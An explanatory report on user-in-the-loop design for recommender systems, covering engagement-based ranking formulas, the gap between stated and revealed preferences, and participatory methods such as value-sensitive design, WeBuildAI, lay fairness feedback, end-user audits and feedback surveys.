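# User-in-the-loop design for algorithmic systems: how users' values and expectations shape what recommenders show

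## What a user-in-the-loop system is

User-in-the-loop design means building an algorithmic system so that the people who use it can state their own standards for it, change what it does and check the result. They can do this while engineers are still designing the system or later, in daily use, through a setting, a survey answer or a written request. The idea applies to any software that makes choices on people's behalf, but most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, which select and order items such as news stories, posts or films for each user.

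Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), so its operator needs other evidence of what each person wants. Most of that evidence is behaviour. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes a feedback loop in which the operator collects data on what users do, a model learns from the data, and its recommendations influence what users do next. In that sense, every recommender already has its users in a loop, whether they know it or not. User-in-the-loop design also lets users make deliberate choices about the recommendations themselves, beyond choosing an item from the list.

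### Operators, users and the public

The term "user-in-the-loop" echoes the older "human-in-the-loop". Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a human-in-the-loop system as one in which a human operator supervises an automated process, handles exceptions and steps in when something goes wrong. A pilot monitoring an autopilot is a typical example. Machine learning has a more modest version, in which workers label the examples that a model learns from. According to Rahwan, the human in the loop both catches the system's mistakes and is accountable for them.

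Nobody disputes the pilot's goal of landing safely. Rahwan argues that this approach fails for systems with broad effects on society, such as fleets of self-driving cars or the news filters that influence the political beliefs of millions, because people disagree about what those systems should aim for. Under what Rahwan calls society-in-the-loop, the public has to settle trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and decide who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Builders then have to put those decisions into the system, and someone has to check that they did. Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, drew the same contrast in a 2016 blog post about bail and parole. Software that assists a judge keeps a human in the loop, though the judge may grow complacent and leave the decisions to the software. Society would be in the loop if the software learned from the public's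 values and the public could test and audit it.

In a user-in-the-loop system, the person being served sets the standard for what the system should do, and that standard may differ from one user to the next. In a newspaper's app, for example, a reader who asks for more about the local council, and gets it, is a user in the loop. An editor who checks the automated front page before it goes live is a human in the loop, and a law that requires the app to show every reader some election coverage brings society into the loop.

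The line between human-in-the-loop and user-in-the-loop systems is not always clear. Rahwan counts anyone who marks an email as spam among the humans in the loop, and that person is also a user. But the mark mainly helps train a shared filter for a shared purpose, so it belongs with the work of labellers. Marking spam would become user-in-the-loop design if each person could decide what counts as spam in their own inbox.

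Having a user in the loop does not settle whether the user or the software is in charge. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) borrow the concept of a supervisor from control engineering, meaning someone who plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the outcome. They redraw a simple model of the exchange between a user and a recommender, first with the user as supervisor and then with the software as supervisor, and find that both drawings fit. In the second, the software monitors the user through clicks and controls the user through recommendations. The argument is purely theoretical, but it is a fair warning that a recommender can steer users even when they are in the loop.

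### How a recommender makes its list

Scoring every item for every visit would take too long, so large recommenders work in stages. Retrieval picks a small pool of candidates from everything available. Ranking scores the candidates and puts them in order. Finally, the system adjusts the list using rules that an item's own score can't capture, such as a limit on how many items by one author can appear near the top.

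The social network X publishes code for its For You feed, so the feed is an unusually easy example to follow. According to the description that X (2026) released with its May update, the system retrieves posts from two sources. The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is the rest of the network. To search it, one part of a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another part does the same for each post, and the system takes the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain words the user has muted. A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost, mute or report each remaining post, and a formula combines these estimates into a score. The last stage adjusts the results by lowering the scores of repeated authors and removing spam, violent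 material and deleted posts. Twitter, as X was called until 2023, also described its earlier pipeline as having three main stages.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post, gives figures for how X selects and ranks posts. Its writer read X's August 2026 code with the help of AI, so the figures are one reader's account, not X's own. A few thousand posts enter the pool, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later posts.

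The score at the ranking stage usually has this form:

score(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and the sum runs over every kind of action k, such as a click or a share. The term fₖ(u,i) is the prediction for that action, normally the probability that the user will take action k on the item, and wₖ is the weight the operator gives it. These predictions and the recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing times behind them are called engagement signals. Weights can be negative, so on X a high predicted chance that someone will block the author or report the post lowers the post's ranking.

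Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main weights in X's algorithm as of August 2026: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. Such figures date quickly because platforms tend to change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of the code Twitter released in 2023.

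The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done, so one copied link does not count for as much as forty likes. If the model puts the chance of a like at 10% and the chance of a copied link at 0.1%, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the copied link adds only 0.02, even though its weight is forty times larger.

### Why clicking is a poor way to ask

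Suppose a news app has three stories for a reader, and its operator gives each click a weight of 1 and each share a weight of 5.

| Story | Predicted click | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40 |
| National politics | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.17 |
| Local council | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.13 |

The celebrity story ranks first and the council story last. Suppose this reader cares about local news and would like to see it first. The formula has no term for that preference, so with its predicted shares unchanged, the council story would need a predicted click above 0.35 to rank first, more than four times its current value. The operator can't put it first with any pair of positive weights, because it has the lowest predicted clicks and no advantage in predicted shares.

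Clicking as usual does little to supply one. A click on the celebrity story may come from boredom or a good headline, but the system records it as evidence of interest. Ignoring the council story counts against that story, even if the reader learned all they needed from the headline. And if retrieval leaves council stories out of the pool, the reader never has one to click on. Council meetings are also rarely popular, and *Towards Responsible Media Recommendation* (2021) notes that an algorithm built to maximise interaction may learn to recommend whatever a person liked before, or whatever is popular in general.

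A reader could try to change their recommendations by opening every council story and skipping every celebrity one. A "not interested" button also helps, where an app has one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis described the heavy weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula as good for users, but said more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. Changing the recommendations this way is hard work, and the reader can't know how much will be enough. Rakova and Chowdhury propose a measure called the barrier-to-exit, which is roughly how much effort a user must spend before the system registers that their preference has changed. The barrier could be high for someone who has clicked on celebrity stories for years.

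In their 2017 review, *Interacting with Recommenders*, Jugovac and Jannach observed that users of many real applications could only select one of the items shown. They could not report that a recommendation was out of date or based on a misinterpretation of something they had done.

### Preferences, values and expectations

In economics, a revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in a survey, a setting or a written request. The three-story formula uses only revealed preferences, but the reader's wish for local news is a stated one.

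In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed and interviewed 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24 about how they make sense of the gap between the news they say they want and the news they engage with. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, scores as unreliable. The participants blamed feeds that rank by engagement. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, they made one that they found more satisfying than an engagement-maximising feed and that had more reliable sources. The study shows that people with this gap can recognise it and, when given the means, choose differently, at least for someone else. It cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded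 the four people in whom they found none.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Researchers asked the users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the users follow and one selected by the algorithm. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with and to the ranking formula counting an angry reply as interest. Some of the difference may also arise because people choose whom to follow partly by their values, so posts from strangers will tend to fit those values less well.

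Stated preferences are not necessarily the true ones. People's answers can be flattering, which is partly why Kim and colleagues used an imaginary person, and can be inconsistent from one occasion to the next. Behavioural data also covers thousands of items with no extra effort from the user, whereas nobody will answer a survey about every post. The narrower case for asking is that a stated preference can express a person's considered judgement about what they ought to see, which a click cannot.

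Many stated preferences reflect an underlying value. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", such as caring, tradition and independence. They take this definition from value-sensitive design, an approach that builds human values into technology from the start. The reader who wants council news might feel a duty to the neighbourhood, or might want to keep an eye on the people who set local taxes.

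An expectation, unlike a value, is what a user assumes the system will do, for instance that it will obey a setting or will not track them on other sites. A system can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose a reader values local news. An app that finds local stories by secretly tracking the reader's phone serves that value but violates the reader's expectations. If the app instead fills the screen with celebrities, as the reader has come to expect, it meets the expectation without serving the value.

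Users' expectations, unlike their values, can also be wrong about how a system works. Someone who mutes the word "election" on X may assume that politics will disappear, but the filter still lets through political posts that don't use that word. The designer can either widen the filter or explain more clearly what it does. A clearer explanation would not help if the feed gave no weight to what the person cares about.

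### The loop, one step at a time

The loop starts when the user expresses a standard. In the news app, the reader might move a slider, tick a box for local news or type a sentence. Jugovac and Jannach write that users can do this both before the recommendations appear, by stating their preferences, and afterwards, by reacting to what they got.

Next, the system has to turn the standard into a rule or a score. Suppose the operator adds a third term to the formula, equal to 1 if the story covers the reader's council and 0 if it does not, with a weight of 0.30. The council story's score rises from 0.13 to 0.43, just ahead of the celebrity story's 0.40. Somebody also has to decide which stories count as covering the council, which is harder than the arithmetic. A classifier that tags every article naming the town will also tag football results.

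Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, described how large companies already changed their recommenders to address problems such as clickbait. Designers noticed a problem, trained a model on labelled examples to detect it, and adjusted the ranking to show less of it. This worked for a range of problems, but users and others affected had rarely taken part, so companies focused on the problems their designers happened to notice. They argued for recommenders that learn people's values through continuing interaction with them.

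The new rule can act at any stage of the pipeline, and the stage affects whether and how the output changes. A bonus at the ranking stage raises council stories that retrieval has already found. If retrieval found none, the reader sees no change. Re-ranking, which reorders items that another system has already selected, has the same limit. A rule at the final stage, such as requiring one council story in every top five, guarantees a place for council stories but may force in a dull one on a day with little council news.

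Finally, the user sees the result and corrects it. After a week of planning notices, the reader may decide that a weight of 0.30 was too much. A real app would not show them that number, so they would just move the slider back a little. At a weight of 0.10, the council story scores 0.23, behind the celebrity story and ahead of national politics. Correction works better when people can see why an item appeared. Jugovac and Jannach give the example of Amazon, which explained its recommendations and let customers exclude the items they were based on, so that a present for a nephew need not affect recommendations for years.

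Each step can fail while the others work, so a design needs more than one test. The four questions below are this report's own criteria, not an established standard.

1. Can users express their standard? A row of topic sliders suits the reader who wants council news and is useless to one who wants accurate news on any topic. Fixed menus make people's answers easy to compare but hold them to the designer's categories. Open-ended requests let people use their own terms, and leave more for the system to interpret.

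2. Does the output change? The cleanest check compares what the same person would see at the same moment with the control on and with it off. Satisfaction scores cannot answer this. Stray, Halevy and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, connected to nothing, may still have pleased their users.

3. Do users recognise the change? The same authors point to the opposite failure, in which people do not perceive even large effects of controls that work. A sense of control and actual control can therefore come apart in both directions, and a study that measures one has not measured the other. Someone who cannot tell that a setting did anything has no basis for correcting it, and may well stop using it.

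4. Do they still endorse it later? Many people say that they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect, and the 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues argues that informed, reflective judgements deserve more trust than immediate ones. It suggests showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations and their own use, giving them time to think, and then asking how well it all matched their goals. A reader who asked for council news in January, got it, noticed it and by March wishes they had not asked has a system that passes the first three tests and fails this one.

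## Involving users in design and testing

The makers of a news app choose its topics, data and ranking formula before most people open it, and those choices limit what any later control can do. Readers can also adjust only the controls that the makers decided to build. Some researchers therefore involve users before launch, to help set the standards for the system, and again afterwards, to check whether it meets them.

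### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing value-sensitive design at the University of Washington around 1990. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) describes the three kinds of investigation that the method combines. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out who has a stake in the system and which values are at issue. A news app's stakeholders would include the councillors in its stories as well as its readers. In the empirical investigation, researchers use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what those people care about and how they act on it. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features of an existing product or a new design help or hinder those values.

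Designers are supposed to go back and forth between the three. They might learn from interviews that readers who want council news also dislike location tracking. They would then add privacy to their list of values and look for another way to find local stories, such as asking for a postcode. One technique for settling such choices is called value dams and flows. Designers first remove every option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour the remaining options that many people like.

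Le Dantec and colleagues have criticised the method for starting from a ready-made list of values, which can hide values that matter in a particular case. Researchers are meant to correct the list through empirical work, but this only works if they are willing to change it.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted value-sensitive design to algorithms. Accuracy alone does not make people accept an algorithm. In a blog post about the paper, Haiyi Zhu (2018) points to studies in which both experts and laypeople resisted algorithms even after being shown to predict better than humans. The method has five steps, beginning with understanding the stakeholders and ending with testing whether people accept the algorithm, how accurate it is and what effects it has. The team tried it on software to help WikiProjects, the groups of Wikipedia editors who work on a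 shared subject, recruit and settle in new members.

### Where practitioners and users differ

Chen and colleagues studied whether a company's own staff could guess what users want, using a leading Chinese platform for meals, travel and other local services. After a literature review and two focus groups, they interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners: six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. Users and practitioners both recognised the five values in the table, but they often judged them differently.

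| Value | Practitioners | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Click rates, purchase rates and other numbers; accuracy before variety | Time spent finding something good; some want variety more than accuracy |
| Privacy | Collect data with consent and remove identifying details | Worry about companies sharing data; some dislike being profiled at all |
| Transparency | Give a short reason beside each item | Mostly unconcerned until something goes wrong |
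| Fairness | Similar exposure for similar shops, equally good information for all users | The same price for everyone, no paid placement |
| Trustworthiness | Vet merchants and filter out fake reviews | A few bad shops or fake ratings cast doubt on the whole list |

The practitioners had worked on most of these problems, but their solutions often missed what bothered users. One engineer described a rule that adds variety by putting at least three categories in the top ten. Users wanted variety, but several found the mixture messy and full of things they would never order. The platform also showed reasons for its recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users had not noticed them, and others thought they were too vague to help. Some said they would rather know which of their data the system used, or what had happened when a recommendation went badly wrong.

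Interviews with thirty people on one platform can show that such gaps exist, but not how common they are. The interviewees said little about controllability and autonomy, so Chen and colleagues dropped both from their list, an awkward result for user-in-the-loop design. Perhaps people ordering lunch don't much want control, or perhaps they rarely ask for something no app has offered them. Interviews alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

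### WeBuildAI: users write the rule

In Zhu and colleagues' method, designers still interpret what people say and make the trade-offs. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to hand more of that work to the participants. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that finds organisations to take surplus food from shops and caterers and has volunteers deliver it. Each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day. Overall, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the food. Sending more to needier places could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

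The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. These were travel time, the type of donation, the size of the organisation, how recently and how often it had received food, and the poverty, income and food access of its area.

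Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions that showed two imaginary organisations and asked which should get the donation. From the answers, the researchers fitted a personal model of this form:

score(i,x) = Σₖ βᵢₖ xₖ

Here x is a possible recipient, xₖ is its value on factor k (such as travel time), and βᵢₖ is the weight that participant i's answers imply for that factor. The fitting method allows for some inconsistency in the answers. The formula closely resembles the one that ranks posts in a feed, but the weights come from a participant's judgements rather than from the operator.

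Participants could also write a model by hand, giving points to each factor. While doing this, one volunteer noticed that their earlier answers had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size should not count. Fifteen people then compared their own model with the fitted one on 50 new questions. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own. One of the five kept his model although it predicted only 76% of his new answers, against 90% for the fitted model. He thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case choices.

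For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. If one model ranks three recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins.

The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. These weights can change the winner. If the first model in the example had three times the second's weight, A would beat B by 6 points to 5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and each group's average ranking of them, then makes the final choice.

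Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its top choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Outcome | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
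| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index runs from 0, when every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one organisation gets them all. Choosing at random would have lowered it further, to 32, but without accounting for need or distance.

These deliveries were simulated with only some of the dispatchers' constraints, such as opening hours, and the gains could shrink when real organisations turn food down. The test also compares an algorithm with busy people rather than with an algorithm that engineers designed alone. A simple formula with one weight for distance and another for poverty might have done as well, so the table is better evidence for using an algorithm than for involving users in its design.

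The evidence for involving users comes mostly from the interviews. All the participants said including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. The staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that some gave equal weight to recipients' needs. However, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

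### Lay judgements of fairness

Building a personal model takes hours. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) instead gave 58 lay people 20 minutes to look through decisions by a model that accepts or rejects loan applications. Participants could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change the weight of any factor behind it. The researchers then reversed the outcome of each decision that participants had marked unfair, added it to the training data and retrained the model.

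These participants never saw the effect of their feedback. In a second study, 66 people worked with a model that retrained after each correction, and they could watch its fairness scores change. The table shows the results of each study when the researchers pooled everyone's "unfair" marks. The acceptance ratio is the worst-treated group's acceptance rate divided by the best-treated group's, so 1 means equal rates.

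| | First study, before | First study, after | Second study, before | Second study, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Acceptance ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Acceptance ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the first study, the model lost a little accuracy and the gaps between groups narrowed slightly. In the second, the ratio improved for marital status but fell for gender and age. The two studies used different training data, so this does not show that watching the scores made people's feedback worse.

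Each person in the second study saw only their own copy of the model. On a measure that compares error rates between groups, these personal copies became about 5% fairer across age groups on average, while the model that combined everyone's corrections became 13% less fair. Corrections that make separate models fairer can apparently make a single model less fair when a developer combines them.

The participants may not have been aiming at these measures. In the first study, they adjusted the weight for car ownership most often. Of the 49 people who changed any weights, 39 changed that one, cutting it by 63% on average. When the researchers asked the second group what fairness meant, 31 of the 66 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. Only 25 chose the view that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, which is closer to what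 the acceptance ratio measures. Someone who thinks car ownership should not affect loan decisions could get the change they wanted even as the ratio for gender fell.

This also makes bad feedback hard to recognise. Taka and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately make a model less fair. Developers would need an agreed measure of fairness to identify that person, but the lack of one was a reason for asking lay people.

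### Audits by users

Once a system is running, users can look for its failures. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that audits by researchers and practitioners alone can miss problems that arise only in use. Users are well placed to notice these problems, but one person's complaint is easy to dismiss, and few people have time to check thousands of outputs.

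Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to get round this. They tested it on Perspective API, software that scores comments for toxicity. Publishers such as *The New York Times* have used Perspective API to reject comments or flag them for review.

According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the auditor begins by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool then takes about 30 seconds to predict how that person would rate a much larger set. So few ratings are enough because Perspective's training data includes individual raters' judgements, which the tool uses to fill in the auditor's missing ones. Many recommenders use the same technique, collaborative filtering, to predict what a person will like.

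Next, the auditor picks a topic or types some words, and a chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings. The auditor reads the comments behind the differences, selects examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The 17 people who tried IndieLabel found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received less attention. Lam and colleagues report that Perspective was too lenient with veiled forms of hate and too strict with slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. The auditors did not always agree, so the developer still has to decide whom to follow. For example, some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it.

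The tool compares Perspective with a prediction of the auditor's opinion, so some of the differences on the chart will be prediction errors. Auditors can catch these by reading the comments before reporting a difference. It is harder to catch cases where the tool wrongly predicts that the auditor would agree with Perspective, because the auditor may never look at those comments.

Lam told Stanford HAI that a third party could run such audits without the company's help, but would then have to rely on public pressure to get anything changed. The article also suggests adapting the approach to feed ranking, which would be harder because no two people see the same feed. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes how people audit such systems in daily life. They start on impulse, stop and resume, and may run several audits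 at once, often relying on second-hand knowledge and their own biases. The paper recommends tools that supply background knowledge and prompts. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* calls users' discovery of harm "far too rare", even with tools like IndieLabel available, because most people lack the skills, time and resources.

### HERMES

*Project HERMES*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, applies value-sensitive design to recommenders. KInIT sorted stakeholders by how strongly a recommender affects their values and how much influence they have over its design, and gave priority in its workshops to people with much at stake and little influence. Participants ranked a list of values and discussed scenarios in which those values conflict. Business stakeholders emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outsiders emphasised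 users' well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could implement, such as accuracy and transparency, much like the engineers Chen and colleagues interviewed.

The project then turns each value into a norm, the norm into a design requirement, and the requirement into a technical solution. For the reader who wants council news, the value might be taking part in local life. The norm could be that residents should hear about decisions that affect them, and the requirement could be one council story in every top five. The solution would be a classifier that recognises council stories and a rule that reserves a place for them. People who agree about the value can still disagree about the norm, the requirement or the solution.

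KInIT has also turned this kind of work into a self-assessment and checklist, published in July 2026 as *D2.1 Validated self assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*. The reliability of its answers will depend on the quality of the tests behind them. The HERMES team examined five publications on recommenders with several objectives and found that shared code had spread errors from one study to the next, which made the studies seem to confirm one another.

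### Objections and replies

These studies used small groups of volunteers. Lee and colleagues recruited most of their participants through the charity's mailing list, and all but one of them were white. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries work. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The researchers say that elections and public meetings also depend on volunteers, and that they planned to recruit the missing groups next.

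How much a small or unrepresentative sample matters depends on the task. One auditor can find a real failure, though even 17 auditors are too few to estimate how common it is. But when participants set the weights of a shared algorithm, any group missing from the sample has no influence on the result. Recruiting online brings in more people, but often for less time. Many participants in the loan study felt rushed, and Taka and colleagues recommend giving people at least an hour.

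People may also choose differently when nothing depends on the choice. Nobody in the loan studies lost money if a borrower failed to repay. In the food study, the way of asking changed the answer. One employee favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. The researchers therefore asked in both ways, showed people where their answers conflicted and let them choose. She chose the model based on the pairs, which she considered more practical. IndieLabel avoids much of the problem by starting from real comments and scores. But none of these studies deployed a changed system, so they don't show whether people would still endorse it once it had been in use for a while.

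Designers also keep much of the power to interpret users' input. Lee and colleagues selected the factors, left out the type of organisation in case it prompted prejudice, and chose the Borda rule as the voting method. Taka and colleagues took "unfair" to mean that the decision should be reversed, although a participant might have thought the outcome was right but the reason wrong. The best remedy so far is to let people inspect these interpretations. Participants in the food study saw graphs of their own models and of each group's average, and could reject a model that misrepresented them. They could not easily challenge the voting method, because several had trouble thinking of an alternative.

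Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, object to adding up individual preferences when people deeply disagree. They propose that people debate, hear from those whom the system harms most, and perhaps write a joint proposal instead of voting. Lee and colleagues accept that polarised groups may need open debate as well as a vote. Debate takes longer and may not end in agreement, but it can reveal reasons that a ranking omits.

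The method would be harder to apply to a news feed than to food deliveries. The charity's algorithm used about eight factors and took five seconds to rank a few hundred recipients, whereas a feed may use hundreds of factors and has to respond almost at once. Lee and colleagues say that their method would need further work to handle either that many factors or that speed. A vote could settle the rules that all readers share, such as how much election coverage everyone gets, but it would not show which readers want to read about the council.

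## Survey answers and feedback buttons as ranking signals

A large feed has too many users for workshops, but its operator can ask some of them about the item they have just seen. It can then train a model on those few answers to predict the rest. Users can also give an opinion unasked, through buttons such as "not interested".

### From a few answers to a score for every item

Suppose the news app asks a small random sample of readers "Was this worth your time?" after they open a story. The operator trains a model on the answers, using what it knows about those readers and stories. The model can estimate the chance of a "yes" for any reader and story, including readers who have never seen the survey. The operator adds this estimate to the ranking formula as a term with its own weight.

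Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for the celebrity story, 0.7 for national politics and 0.9 for the local council, and the operator sets the weight to 0.5.

| Story | Score from clicks and shares | Predicted survey value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
| National politics | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.52 |
| Local council | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.58 |

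The order reverses, although the reader is no more likely to click on the council story than before. The result depends on the weight the operator chooses as well as on readers' answers. The celebrity story stays first if the weight is below about 0.39, and the order reverses completely only if the weight is above 0.46.

Meta runs a system of this kind on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to two categories and weights them to correct for some kinds of people responding less often than others.

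A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. Meta instead trains a small model on top of the main one. Its inputs include the main model's predictions, such as the chance of a like, so it mainly has to learn how those predictions relate to people's survey answers.

Meta previously guessed people's interests with a set of rules. Judging by the survey answers, 48.3% of the videos that the rules marked as a match were correct, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, the model raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also uses the model's predictions at the retrieval stage to find more candidate videos.

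The better ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because Meta trained the model on much the same question it used to judge the result. The rise in engagement isn't conclusive either. Meta introduced the survey because it considered engagement an unreliable guide to what people want.

### When more clicks mean a worse feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain how engagement can mislead even a well-meaning platform. They model users with inconsistent preferences, whose choices in the moment differ from what they actually want. The platform in the model tries to benefit its users as much as possible but can observe only their engagement.

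Suppose a reader spends 10 minutes a day in the news app and, on reflection, values the visit as much as 15 minutes of other free time, a gain of 5 minutes. The operator then separately tries two changes that each lengthen the visit to 14 minutes, so it can't tell their effects apart by time spent. Teasing headlines keep the reader scrolling but add nothing they value, so the gain shrinks to 1 minute. Better council coverage raises the value of the visit to 22 minutes, so the gain grows to 8.

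More teasing headlines might stretch the visit to 16 minutes. The reader would then lose more from using the app than they gained, and might delete it after thinking it over. The model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* produces the same pattern, with engagement climbing steadily until people suddenly quit altogether.

To tell the two changes apart, the operator needs evidence of what the reader thinks on reflection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) arranges signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative, based on how consciously the person acted. A survey answer is usually more deliberate than a click, though someone who wants to get back to their videos may tap the first option they see.

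Large platforms have run into similar problems. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) cite a Facebook experiment that lifted, for a random group of users, some of the ranking penalties on clickbait and other poor content. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, by about 0.4% on one measure, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group.

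A one-month test would have favoured the clickbait. Yet most platforms do not run comparisons longer than a business quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, and staff often earn bonuses and promotions for raising engagement.

Some kinds of engagement reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also studied this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the full paper on the 715 X users. They compared the values in the posts people liked, reposted and replied to with each person's own values, and scored the match from −1 to 1.

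| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies matched people's values least, yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and X's August 2026 weights still favoured replies. An operator might bring a feed closer to its users' values just by giving replies less weight, without asking users anything. However, the evidence is thin, since it comes from 961 actions by 149 people.

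### What platforms have learned from surveys

Companies rarely publish their experience with surveys. Cunningham and colleagues held a one-day workshop for 18 people, including representatives of seven major platforms, and wrote up what the participants agreed on along with the public evidence. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items to train predictive models. Several said that at least one of these models was correlated with long-term retention (how many people keep coming back), but that other surveys had not shown this. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about this correlation.

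The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive", an assessment that includes smaller companies, which find surveys harder to run. Surveys take effort to design, they interrupt users, and a small service may not get enough answers to learn from. Many platforms therefore use them only to track general sentiment. Pinterest goes further and uses them to assess new ranking models before launch, asking users about qualities such as inspiration and relevance.

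The predictions are often weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. Predictions this weak can still improve a feed on average, over billions of ranking decisions, but for an individual they are little better than a guess. The reader who wants council news could easily get a prediction of 0.5 when they would have answered with an emphatic yes.

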